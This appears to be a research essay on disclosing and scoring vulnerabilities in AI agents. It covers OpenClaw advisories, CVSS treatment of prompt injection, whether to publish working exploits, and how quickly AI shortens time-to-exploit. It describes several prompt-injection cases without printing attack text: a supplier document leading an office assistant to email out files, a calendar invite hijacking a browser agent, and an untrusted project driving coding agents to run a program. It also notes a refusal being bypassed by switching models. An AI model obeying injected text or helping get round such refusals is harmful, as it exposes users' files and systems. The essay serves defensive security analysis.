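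In June, Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* listed 401 CVE records. This later figure can't be compared directly with 255, which counts GitHub advisories. Duplicates also complicate the totals, and Corgea labels several OpenClaw entries as duplicate advisories.

Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, its popularity attracted researchers, and the project publishes what they find, so its hundreds of advisories don't show that it is hundreds of times less secure than an agent with one. A hosted competitor with the same mistakes could have no public advisories. At the CVE Program's July forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security made a similar argument about CVE as a whole, attributing part of its growth to the larger number of organisations that now report flaws.

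The count is still evidence of real problems. Radical Notion reports an average severity of 7.0 out of 10, though only 11 of the 401 records had a known public exploit and none was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. The descriptions are more informative than the total. Kodem's *openclaw vulnerabilities* includes a flaw that let Telegram users skip a check on who may give commands. Corgea lists a similar flaw for the chat service QQ, and NixOS lists one that let a WhatsApp group's identifier satisfy a check meant for trusted senders. These flaws may have separate causes in the code, but they suggest that OpenClaw had trouble enforcing the same permission across chat services. A reviewer could use that pattern to decide which service to test next.

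The advisories also leave out some of the harm. Ristig and Hill describe a campaign in which attackers uploaded over 1,100 malicious skills to OpenClaw's public collection. Under the CVE rules, those skills count as malware rather than vulnerabilities, so a user could install every security update and still run one of them.

Many scanners and compliance reports search by CVE number, and Ristig and Hill warn that flaws without one may not appear in them. In August, Kodem's list still identified several high-severity OpenClaw flaws only by their GitHub numbers. Outside organisations can fill some of the gaps. For one path traversal flaw, the record shown by GCVE (2026) came from the security company VulnCheck and linked to OpenClaw's advisory.

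### Scoring an attack that works some of the time

A CVSS base score combines ratings for how an attacker reaches a flaw and how much harm follows. None of the ratings measures how often an attack succeeds. In version 3.1, an analyst rates attack complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An attack that works in 70% of attempts could reasonably get either rating.

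For the office assistant, the attacker needs a supplier's account, and the employee has to ask for a summary. If the main harm is a serious loss of confidentiality, the version 3.1 formula gives the following scores.

| Analyst's judgement | Base score |
|---|---|
| Low complexity; serious leak; harm stays within the assistant's own security boundary | 5.7 |
| The same, but high complexity because some attempts fail | 4.8 |
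| The same as the first row, but the agent can read only files of limited importance | 3.5 |
| The same as the first row, but the harm crosses into a system under separate control | 6.8 |

The agent's permissions matter more here than the attack's reliability. Two careful analysts could reach scores 1.1 points apart because they draw the assistant's boundary in different places. An advisory should publish the individual ratings along with the total so customers can see which assumption to change.

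A lower score for an unreliable attack can be misleading, because an attacker can keep trying. CVSS version 4.0 handles this slightly better, with a separate rating called "attack requirements" for conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, including cases that may need several attempts. But that rating has only two values, so the advisory should also give the measured success rate and the number of attempts.

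Customers can adjust a CVSS severity score for their own installations. A company whose assistant reads only public brochures can lower the importance of confidentiality, while a law firm can raise it. The OpenClaw record on the NixOS tracker leaves the fields for these adjustments undefined, as public records usually do, because the publisher can't know what each customer's agent can read. CVSS 4.0 assumes the most serious values for undefined fields, so a customer who never fills them in may get a score that is too high.

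OWASP's proposed AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS score and adds ratings for agent properties such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictability. If a simple chatbot and an agent that can run commands overnight have the same path traversal flaw, this could help a company decide which to fix first. But most of the added ratings describe the agent rather than the flaw, so they are less useful for ranking two flaws in the same agent. Broad access to tools may also be counted twice, since it may already have raised the impact ratings in CVSS.

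### Registers outside CVE

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts a wider range of failures than CVE. It is an open register for problems in models, datasets and complete AI systems, and its categories cover ethics and performance as well as security. A report that a model has become much easier to mislead could fit there even if nobody can identify a faulty line of code. But a company's patching software probably won't check for AVID numbers.

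GitHub advisories are more useful for open-source agents because they link to the package and its fixed versions. The Model Context Protocol project uses them for both private reports and public notices, and GitHub assigns any CVE numbers in the same process. When one SDK has a flaw, its maintainers check whether the others share it, so that the maintainers of all affected SDKs can publish their advisories together.

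GCVE, a decentralised alternative to CVE, lets approved organisations issue identifiers under their own numbering. It also republishes CVE records, so OpenClaw's path traversal flaw appears as both CVE-2026-28453 and GCVE-0-2026-28453. Anyone counting flaws across several registers has to match these identifiers first to avoid counting the same flaw more than once.

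## What is gained and what is risked by publishing a working exploit?

GitLab's advisory listed the versions with the prompt injection flaw, but most administrators couldn't open the exploit. The person who found the office assistant's flaw also has to decide whether to make the exploit public. Publishing it would let customers test their own installations, but it would also let anyone with a supplier's account try to steal a file.

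### What defenders gain

Customers have more reason to test an agent themselves than to test most other software, because whether an attack works depends on the permissions, instructions and approval settings each customer chose. A company can learn from an advisory that version 2.3 is affected, but 20 attempts with a canary file would show whether its own settings stop the attack. However, the test has to include a working attack passage, and anyone who downloads it can replace the canary file's name with that of a real file. Customers who never run the test face that risk too.

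Publishing an exploit can also put pressure on a vendor that ignores reports. But the finder can show the vendor a working demonstration in private, so publication adds pressure only if the vendor has seen it and still does nothing. Announcing a publication date in advance creates much of the same pressure while the exploit is still secret.

Outsiders who have the exploit can test a fix for gaps like those Shen and colleagues found in Codex's patches. But a few independent testers could do this without the exploit being published.

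Other developers can learn from the pattern of a published exploit. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the three vendors shipped similar default configurations, so organisations that used these agents in automated workflows could have been exposed in the same way. Developers of similar products would need to know where the untrusted text entered and what the agent could do with it, but usually not the attacker's exact words.

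### What attackers gain

An exploit for ordinary software saves an attacker from writing code, but the office assistant's exploit is a paragraph of prose, so an attacker needs almost no skill to use it.

Keeping the paragraph secret is only a partial defence, though. CVE-Genie showed that AI agents can often rebuild an exploit cheaply without a public proof of concept. Someone who learns that a supplier's document can make the assistant send out files could keep writing new passages until one works. Secrecy makes the attack slower and more expensive, which helps most when customers are about to receive a fix.

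Publication is most dangerous for customers who can't update yet or don't know they should. It can also endanger users of other products. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, built an exploit for Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked unchanged on two other Claude models and on OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, so a fix from Anthropic would not have protected Codex users.

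Someone who finds a vulnerability can't privately contact every company that has built a similar agent, which is also a reason to warn people. A public description of the attack pattern would reach those companies without giving attackers tested text to use.

### What happened with ordinary software

Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz et al., 2020) covered 75,807 CVEs over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4%. The median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 because some exploits appeared much later.

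The study measured when people published exploits, not whether attackers used them. It also found that some types of weakness were much more likely than others to get a public exploit, so a comparison of flaws with and without one involves somewhat different kinds of flaw.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* links exploit code to attacks. Kenna, which sold software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. It covers 59,695 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020, with evidence of attacks from several sources, including the security company Fortinet's devices. The report's rounded percentages give these approximate counts:

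| | Attacks observed | No attacks observed | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 780 | 3,100 | 20% |
| No known public code | 1,430 | 54,400 | 2.6% |

Flaws with public exploit code were about eight times as likely to be attacked as those without it. Still, nobody observed attacks on four in five of the flaws with public code, and nearly two-thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code. Among the attacked flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organisations.

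An earlier study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), compared Exploit-DB, a public collection of exploits, with attacks recorded by the security company Symantec and concluded that the collection was a poor guide to which flaws attackers used.

The differences in Kenna Security's data don't show how many attacks the public code caused. Researchers and criminals may both prefer flaws that are easy to exploit in popular software, and a researcher may publish code because attacks have already begun. When Kenna looked only at flaws that let attackers run code remotely, the difference in activity grew to nearly 30-fold. That comparison removes some differences between types of flaw, but not differences in how many organisations use the software.

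Public code may also make attacks easier to see, because it gives defenders a way to find them. The security company Duo reported this explanation in its coverage of the research. Security devices often recognise an attack by its signature, a known pattern in the traffic. If nobody has written a signature for a flaw, attacks on it may never appear in the data.

Kenna Security tested and rejected faster detection as an explanation for early attacks, partly because less than 0.2% of all detections came on the first day after a signature's release. But if attacks had continued at a steady rate for two years, each day would have had about 0.14% of them, so the low first-day figure doesn't rule out attacks that were already under way. Signatures also tended to appear later when the exploit came out before the patch, which is better evidence against this explanation.

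### The 98-day difference

Kenna Security's best-known result is that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code appeared before the patch instead of after it. The previous edition, *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6*, had put the difference at 47 days. That edition studied 473 flaws from 2019, all of which attackers had used, so it couldn't show whether public exploit code made an attack more likely. Only about 6% of the flaws were attacked at 1% or more of organisations.

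Kenna says it ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but its way of measuring time could also explain them. It counted from when the vendor released the patch, so an attack appears earlier if the patch was late.

Suppose two flaws become public on the same day. In both cases someone publishes an exploit on day 20, and attacks begin on day 60. One vendor releases its patch on day 0 and the other on day 50.

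| | Prompt vendor | Slow vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Day 0 | Day 50 |
| Exploit code | Day 20, after the patch | Day 20, before the patch |
| First attack | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Time from patch to attack | 60 days | 10 days |

Kenna's method would show attacks coming 50 days earlier when the exploit preceded the patch, even though the exploit and the attacks came at the same time in both cases. The real data probably reflect both this effect and actual help to attackers.

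Kenna also tested whether early exploits lead to faster repairs. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws when the exploit came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Kenna takes this as evidence that early publication doesn't hurry vendors, but the figures measure how quickly customers installed fixes, not how quickly vendors wrote them. The count also starts when the CVE is published, so waiting for a late patch would add to it. Still, the results don't suggest that customers benefit when an exploit comes out first.

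### Newer evidence

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) provides a more recent comparison. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The companies then disclosed many more vulnerabilities than before.

Mosk compared them with 26 large companies outside China that didn't yet have access. The share of disclosed flaws with public exploit code stayed about the same, so the number with public code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. But the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at around 6.5 a month. A standard score that predicts attacks didn't clearly show that the additional flaws were less attractive to attackers.

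This is encouraging, but the sample included only 13 companies with access and covered just the first months after the launch. The results rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but not a moderate increase. Mosk also didn't test what happens when somebody publishes an exploit for a particular flaw. The total may have stayed steady because attackers have limited time and choose the most rewarding targets. If so, publishing the office assistant's exploit might leave the total number of attacks unchanged but shift some of them to the assistant's customers.

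Data on whether published exploits lead to attacks can also mislead. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) found that 2,225 of the 5,620 attack dates in its first measurement were the dates when exploits appeared in Exploit-DB, which a program had recorded as attacks. After the researchers corrected this, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. A study that used the uncorrected data would have found a strong connection between exploits and attacks, because it would often have counted the same event as both a publication and an attack.

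Secrecy doesn't prevent attacks by people who already know about a flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe earlier research by Bilge and Dumitraş on 18 flaws that attackers exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure, while customers had no warning. After disclosure, many more attackers learned about the flaws at once, and the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Public exploits probably help attackers, but none of these studies can be used to determine how much. There is only a weak case for releasing an exploit before a fix is available, because the possible harm is large and there is little evidence that customers benefit.

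### How far this applies to agents

Researchers who study ordinary software usually assume that a patch removes the flaw. A rule in the office assistant's harness could come close to doing that, but retraining the model might only make the exploit succeed less often. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying, so publishing the exploit after retraining could still expose customers who had installed every update.

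Hosted agents have an advantage here, because once the vendor fixes the agent on its servers, nobody is still running the old version. A model update may also stop a published passage from working, even if the vendor wasn't trying to block it. But a finder can't count on this, since the AI Now exploit worked unchanged on several models.

Attacks on agents may also be harder to detect. In the office assistant example, the stolen file leaves in an ordinary email from an account with permission to send it, so a network device may have no suspicious pattern to recognise. Detection varies even for conventional products. Among attacked flaws in Mosk's data, the first evidence of an attack typically appeared on the day of publication for the Glasswing companies, but 175 days later for Chinese companies. A vendor that finds no reports of attacks after publishing an agent exploit may lack the logs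 that would show them.

### How long to wait

A disclosure deadline stops a vendor from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) describes Google's policy of releasing details within 90 days of telling the vendor, with a few exceptions. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later added 30 days before releasing full details, so that users could install the patch. The CERT Coordination Center has traditionally allowed 45 days.

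The shorter deadline warns customers sooner but leaves less time to find and test a proper fix. An agent vendor in a hurry could block only the passage of text the finder reported and leave the underlying flaw unfixed. Project Zero's additional 30 days make sense for software that customers update themselves. Customers of a hosted agent don't need that time to install anything, but they may need it to search their logs.

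A deadline doesn't help much if the vendor's policy doesn't cover the finding. The AI Now Institute says its demonstration fell outside the disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. A finder in that position can still contact the vendor, but has to propose a deadline without an agreed process.

If nobody knows how to remove the flaw completely, a full fix may never come. Instead of waiting for one, the finder and vendor could agree on a target, such as no leaks in 300 attempts with new passages, and a final date for a public warning. If the vendor misses the target, the finder can publish the risk and the available protections without releasing the passage.

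### How much to publish

A finder can release parts of the record at different times. These are the main options for the office assistant, from least to most detailed:

| What the finder releases | What customers can do with it | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Class and impact:** text in a shared document can make the assistant send out a file | Decide whether to restrict the assistant | The idea for an attack |
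| **Affected versions and conditions:** version 2.3, with outside email allowed and no approval | Check whether they are exposed | A description of vulnerable customers |
| **Detection rule:** look for outside emails with company files soon after the assistant read a supplier's document | Search for past attacks | Hints about how to avoid notice |
| **Redacted steps:** the procedure without the passage | Build a test, with some work | Everything except the wording |
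| **Test with a canary:** the procedure, a working passage and a harmless file | Test their own installation | A passage that may need only a different file name |
| **Full exploit:** the exact passage, documents, settings and logs | Repeat the finder's experiment | A ready-made attack |

A canary makes a test safe for the person running it, but not safe to publish. The vendor could avoid publishing the test by running it for its customers. When a customer pressed a button, the vendor's system would place the document and the canary in an isolated copy of the customer's set-up and show the customer only the result.

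Detection rules need similar care. A rule that searches for the finder's passage would reveal the passage and miss any rewording. A rule based on the sequence of actions would catch more variants and reveal less, but it would also flag some legitimate emails that an employee had requested.

The finder can also give the full exploit to a few vetted researchers and publish less detail. These researchers can then check the fix independently, but someone has to choose who gets access. Project Glasswing restricted a model instead of an exploit, but it shows how much that choice can matter. According to Mosk, companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian companies without it. If only large customers can examine the office assistant's exploit, smaller customers will have to trust the large ones' conclusions.

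### What SkillSecurer's researchers withheld

Mecca and colleagues published most of their work on vulnerable agent skills, including SkillSecurer's code, the test collections and the raw results. They withheld the working exploits and the names of the five skills they had attacked live. They notified the developers of those skills, offered help and allowed 90 days for disclosure.

This division is sensible because most of the public test attacks were planted in copies of skills, so publishing them doesn't expose users of the originals. The live exploits would have worked against software people had already installed.

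The division isn't perfect, because the public code includes a scanner that finds weaknesses and an agent that plants attacks. Scanning each test skill with Claude Sonnet 5 cost about seven to nine cents, so anyone could scan another 954 skills for under $100 at that rate. An attacker could probably rediscover some of the withheld weaknesses this way, but would still have to work out which findings were real and build an exploit. Skill authors can also use the scanner to find and repair those weaknesses first, which is a good reason to publish it.

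Mecca and colleagues plan to release the missing details when the disclosure process ends. Some of their exploits still worked after patching, and the end of a 90-day period doesn't mean that the patches work, so they should check those cases again before publishing them.

### PleaseFix and the limits of one vendor's repair

The security company Zenity waited for a fix before publishing PleaseFix, a group of flaws in browsers with built-in AI agents. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* explains that content such as a calendar invitation could take control of the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. In one attack, the agent sent out files from the user's computer while giving the expected reply. In another, it used its access to a password manager to steal logins.

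Before Zenity publicly disclosed the problem, Perplexity fixed how its Comet browser let the agent act. This protected Comet's users from that problem, and Zenity could then use the announcement to warn people about the wider danger.

But Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, calls the weakness inherent to systems with agents. If he is right, Perplexity's fix did not protect other companies' browsers with the same flaw. Someone who finds such a flaw should try to identify and contact the other vendors before publishing detailed steps. They will inevitably miss some, so the public account should describe the dangerous combination of outside content, private files and an agent that can send data, without including text that an attacker could copy.

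### The AI Now demonstration

The AI Now Institute published its exploit for Claude Code and Codex on 8 July 2026. The exploit let an attacker run a program on a user's computer if the user asked either agent to check an untrusted software project for security problems. The agents were in modes that let them run commands without asking a person, as long as an automated check classified the commands as safe.

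The public files contain instructions for repeating the demonstration and the text that misleads the agent. The researchers replaced the malicious program with a harmless one, and they offer the original to AI laboratories and researchers on request. They also left out tools for automating the attack or adapting it to other systems, and their demonstration stops once the program has run.

This makes the files safer to test, but it hinders an attacker less than it may seem to, because an attacker can find or write another malicious program. The files that got the agent to run the program were the new part, and they are public.

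The AI Now Institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about its findings and offered to help verify them. It doesn't give the date of first contact or either company's response, so readers can't tell how long the companies had to act. It says it published because users needed to protect themselves quickly.

Users could act on the institute's advice, which was not to let agents process untrusted data while those agents could run arbitrary commands or reach sensitive systems. The institute also had little reason to wait for a complete fix, since it believed that no change to the models could remove the flaw. These are good reasons for an early warning, but users could follow the advice without the working files.

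The institute also published a summary that describes the attack type, its impact and the recommended precautions but omits the technical steps. This would have been enough for most organisations to decide whether to restrict their agents. The full files are more useful to researchers who want to check the claim, especially because the institute reports that the attack succeeded "numerous times" without giving the number of attempts or failures.

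Access to the evidence also lets people challenge the conclusions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that agents can't reliably separate data from instructions. But he disputes that this makes them unsuitable for defensive work, and argues for keeping untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems separate. His conclusion is more practical for companies that can redesign their set-up, and it still gives them a reason to act before the models improve.

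The magazine also repeated the attack's main steps. Once a finder publishes details, other people can copy them into articles, tools and training material, so the finder can't take them back if the fix turns out to be incomplete.

### What to release about the office assistant

The finder should send the complete record to the vendor immediately. What they should share with everyone else depends on whether there is a fix and how much it covers.

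| Material | No fix | Fix covers email but not calendar invitations | Tested fix covers all outgoing data, and customers have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, impact and workaround | Publish at the deadline, or sooner if attacks have begun | Publish, including the remaining risk | Publish |
| Versions and conditions | Publish with the workaround | Publish | Publish |
| Detection rule | Give to customers privately | Publish | Publish |
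| Redacted steps | Vendor only | Vetted testers | Publish |
| Test with a canary | Vendor only | Vendor runs it for customers | Publish |
| Full exploit | Vendor only | Vetted testers | Publish if it helps others check the fix |

Until a fix is available, customers might work around the flaw by turning off outside email or keeping suppliers' documents away from the assistant. The finder should test a workaround before recommending it, because customers who turn off email may wrongly believe they are safe if the assistant can still send calendar invitations.

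The risk of publishing is easiest to misjudge after a partial fix. The original exploit no longer works, but an attacker could keep most of the passage and change the request from an email to a calendar invitation. The finder should therefore withhold the wording until the vendor has closed the other routes, even if the advisory already lists the flaw as fixed.

If the vendor relies on model training, the last column may never apply. The finder can still publish the conditions, the measured success rate and a description of the verifier. Vetted testers can use the original passage and write new ones. Customers get the results and the protections that limit the damage.

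If there is evidence that criminals are already using a working passage, keeping the whole flaw secret mainly leaves customers uninformed. The vendor should then immediately tell them how to restrict the assistant and search their logs. It can still keep the passage private, because not every attacker has it.

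## How much time do defenders have once a flaw or its fix is public?

Withholding the passage used to attack the office assistant protects customers only until someone can recreate it. If customers run the assistant on their own machines, the vendor has to send them the fix, and anyone with both the old and new versions can compare the two to look for the flaw. AI systems have made this comparison quick and cheap, so customers may have only hours to install an update before someone tries to attack them.

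### What a fix gives away

A security fix usually changes a small part of a program. The changed lines show where the mistake was, and a new check often shows which input the old version should have rejected. In open-source projects, the fix may be public days before the release because developers discuss and test changes publicly. Closed-source products reveal less, but people can still compare the compiled versions from before and after the fix.

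Suppose version 2.4 of the office assistant adds the approval rule for outside email. Anyone who reads the rule learns that version 2.3 sends those emails without approval, and may notice that the rule doesn't cover calendar invitations. Meged found one flaw after another in Claude Code Action in much the same way. A vendor that runs the assistant only on its own servers avoids most of this problem, because outsiders can't compare the versions.

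Linux developers have often relied on nobody noticing a fix. In May 2026, Hyunwoo Kim realised that the repairs for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how Kim told a closed list of security engineers about the danger while fixing the bug in public without drawing attention to it. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) reports that the developer Brad Spengler then linked to the change on Twitter without comment. A researcher known as _SiCk worked out the flaw from that link and published a working exploit five days before the embargo was due to end.

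jefftk later showed the same change to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security fix. All three said yes. When he gave them only the changed code, Gemini was sure, ChatGPT thought it probably was, and Claude thought it probably wasn't. He ran each test once and included no harmless changes, so the results can't show how many false alarms an attacker would have to sort through. But asking a model about every change to a popular project would cost little.

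A WordPress case from July 2026 shows that people can quickly recognise a fix and build an attack from it, though building the attack is harder. Securonix's *One missing array element* reports that people used AI to compare the patched and unpatched code, and that exploits then appeared on GitHub before most administrators had updated. Tenable's *wp2shell CVE-2026-63030 CVE-2026-60137 frequently asked questions about remote code execution* reports that the first public exploits appeared within hours of the disclosure on 17 July. According to Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026), the discoverer, Adam Kues, also published a detailed write-up, so not every attacker had to start from the patch.

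### How often AI agents can build the exploit

In 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them. The sample was small, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. Still, the gap suggested that a short public description could supply most of what an agent lacked, and CVE-Genie's later results from descriptions alone also suggested this.

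*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test with 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw. That input might only crash the program, and the agent had two hours to turn it into an attack that ran unauthorised code and retrieved a secret from the target. Another AI agent then checked that the attack had used the intended flaw.

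For the main test, the researchers turned off standard defences, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

| Model | Working exploits, defences off | Of those, still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
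| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Even the best model failed on more than four in five flaws, though some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. When the two leading models succeeded, they took an average of 50 to 55 minutes. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per attempt, or about $260 per working exploit counting failed attempts, which is cheap for an attacker with a valuable target. Each model had only one attempt per flaw, and Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours.

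The agents didn't always use the flaw they were given. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 210 times, but in 90 of those runs it used a different flaw, often one near the original. A public description of one flaw could therefore lead an attacker to another that the fix doesn't cover.

ExploitGym doesn't measure how quickly an attacker can turn a patch into an exploit. By default, it withholds the patch and supplies an input that triggers the flaw, which an attacker working from a patch would have to create. It also covers attacks that run code on conventional software. For an attack written in prose, like the one on the office assistant, a description may save the attacker even more of the work.

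Safeguards can slow some attackers. The researchers used special access programmes that turned off the developers' filters. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. But an attacker can switch to a model with weaker filters or none.

### The first hours after disclosure

The most precisely timed case in agent software involves PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together. One of its older servers shipped with authentication turned off, so anyone who could reach it could list the configured agents and run them. How much damage this could do depended on what each owner had allowed the agents to do.

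PraisonAI's maintainers published their advisory on the flaw at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. The security company Sysdig recorded the first request aimed at the flaw at 17:40, three hours and 44 minutes later, according to The Hacker News (2026). A scanner made two passes eight minutes apart, each with about 70 requests. The first pass looked for common mistakes on web servers, and the second for agent software, including PraisonAI.

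The scanner requested the list of agents without logging in but never sent the request that would have started them, so Sysdig saw someone checking for the flaw, not a completed attack. The Hacker News calls this "rapid exploitation", which overstates the evidence. The advisory had described the unprotected functions, so the scanner's operator wouldn't have needed AI to write the check.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, reported an even faster case in August 2026, involving a path traversal flaw in ordinary web software (quoted in Willison, 2026). Developers shared a fix publicly for discussion, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that attempted the same kind of attack.

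The timing suggests that someone had read the fix but doesn't prove it, because automated scanners have tried to escape web folders for decades and a busy site may receive such requests at any time. Madhavapeddy's other finding is stronger. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes him as saying that his own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". When Claude Fable refused the task, he used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead.

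OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) probably describes the same flaw, since it involves the same type of mistake and credits Madhavapeddy with work on the fix. The reporter contacted the OCaml security team on 11 August, the proposed fix became public on 14 August, and the release followed on 20 August. If the flaw is the same, attackers could study the fix for six days before most users could install it.

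| Case in 2026 | What became public | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml web software, August | A proposed fix | Requests resembling the attack | About ten minutes |
| WordPress, July | A patch and advisory | Attacks | Ninety minutes |
| PraisonAI, May | An advisory | A check for vulnerable servers | 3 hours 44 minutes |
| Drupal, a website system, May | A patch | Attacks | Two days |

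The WordPress figure comes from Regional Security Operations Center's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* and the Drupal figure from Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. These delays aren't directly comparable because a scan for vulnerable servers can come long before a break-in. People are also more likely to report fast cases than slow ones, and most flaws in Kenna Security's data had no observed attacks, so the table is a poor guide to the average flaw. Someone running a popular product should still plan for the fast cases.

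### The argument over embargoes

Maintainers debated what to do about this in April and May 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source software. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but were receiving so many reports that handling them all privately was causing more accidental leaks. He was tempted to assume that others could easily rediscover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for those flaws. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that people should treat such flaws as already public.

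Tarreau (2026), another maintainer, argued that embargoes now harm security because users remain exposed while everyone waits. He removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, adds the fix to the public code and issues a release. He also doubted that restricting the strongest models would give defenders much more time, because a determined attacker could run a small model repeatedly until it found the same flaw.

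There is some evidence that flaws are rediscovered quickly. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the Linux flaw nine hours after Kim did. According to Valsorda (2026), maintainers owe researchers a prompt response and credit partly in return for confidentiality while they prepare a fix, but he thinks the premises of that bargain no longer hold. If several people can find the same flaw in a week, one person's silence does much less to keep it secret.

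Tarreau's approach works best when the person who writes the fix can also get it to users immediately. Otherwise, an outsider may notice the fix before other suppliers are ready, as happened in the Linux case, where Kim also fixed the flaw quietly. Another participant asked whether projects might abandon stable releases and tell everyone to use the latest development code, but Tarreau said this would cause more problems than it solved. Someone therefore still has to adapt each fix to the older versions that people use.

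Before a release in October 2026, the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, gave fixes to organisations that package PHP for their users, on condition that they all publish at the same time. One of them, the software supplier Chainguard, published corrected packages more than six hours early. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the foundation defended coordination and complained that attackers could analyse those packages while most users had no fix to install.

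That is a good reason for a shared release time when many suppliers have to act. Chainguard's customers got protection sooner, but everyone else had to wait while a copy of the fix was available online.

### Whether the PHP schedule held

The October release fixed two flaws that could let an outsider take control of a web server without logging in. The security company Wiz had found the first with the help of AI models. Willison reproduces Wiz's timeline and the PHP Foundation's account of the leak, which together with the Chainguard release give this sequence:

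| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reports the flaws to PHP |
| 21 September | PHP acknowledges the reports and begins a coordinated fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers appear on public forums |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that a critical release is coming |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif, another company that had reported the flaws, mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit |
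| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes corrected packages |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned |

The release came 58 days after Wiz's report, so the schedule nearly held, but leaks broke the embargo in the last day. The first leak contained no technical details, but the foundation says Calif's video helped people develop exploits faster. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) also found a website with purported full details and two demonstrations, though it couldn't confirm that the demonstrations worked.

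Both sides of the debate can cite this case. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Critical PHP flaws prompt urgent warning for website owners*, OpenAI said that Calif had independently found a critical PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models Wiz had used. A criminal might have done the same during those 58 days. But on 20 October, PHP's *News Archive* (2026) still described active exploitation as a possibility, and Linux distributions had received the patches before the public did. Releasing the fix in August would have avoided a long wait but left many distributions unprepared.

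According to Wiz, nearly half of the 58 days passed before PHP acknowledged the reports. Shortening that wait would have reduced the risk without taking time away from the people writing and packaging the fix. But a 14-day deadline alone would have made the flaws public on 7 September, two weeks before coordinated work on the fix began.

PHP's advance notice gave administrators most of a day to prepare, but it also revealed to attackers that PHP contained two critical flaws. The PHP project withheld the affected versions and technical details until the release, and reserved the right to publish early if attacks began. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that European and British authorities also told organisations to prepare. Since the CVE numbers were already circulating, PHP's notice probably helped defenders more than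 it helped attackers.

### Ways to reduce the exposure

The main remedies act at different stages, so a shorter embargo can't do the job of a faster update.

| Remedy | What it shortens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter embargo | The time in which someone else may find the flaw before users get a fix | Maintainers who can put the repair ahead of other work |
| Fix released with the disclosure | The time users know about a flaw but can't repair it | A private place to develop and test the fix |
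| Automatic updates | The time between release and installation | A trusted update system and a reliable release |
| Interim protection | The exposure of users who can't update yet | A tested setting, blocking rule or detection rule |

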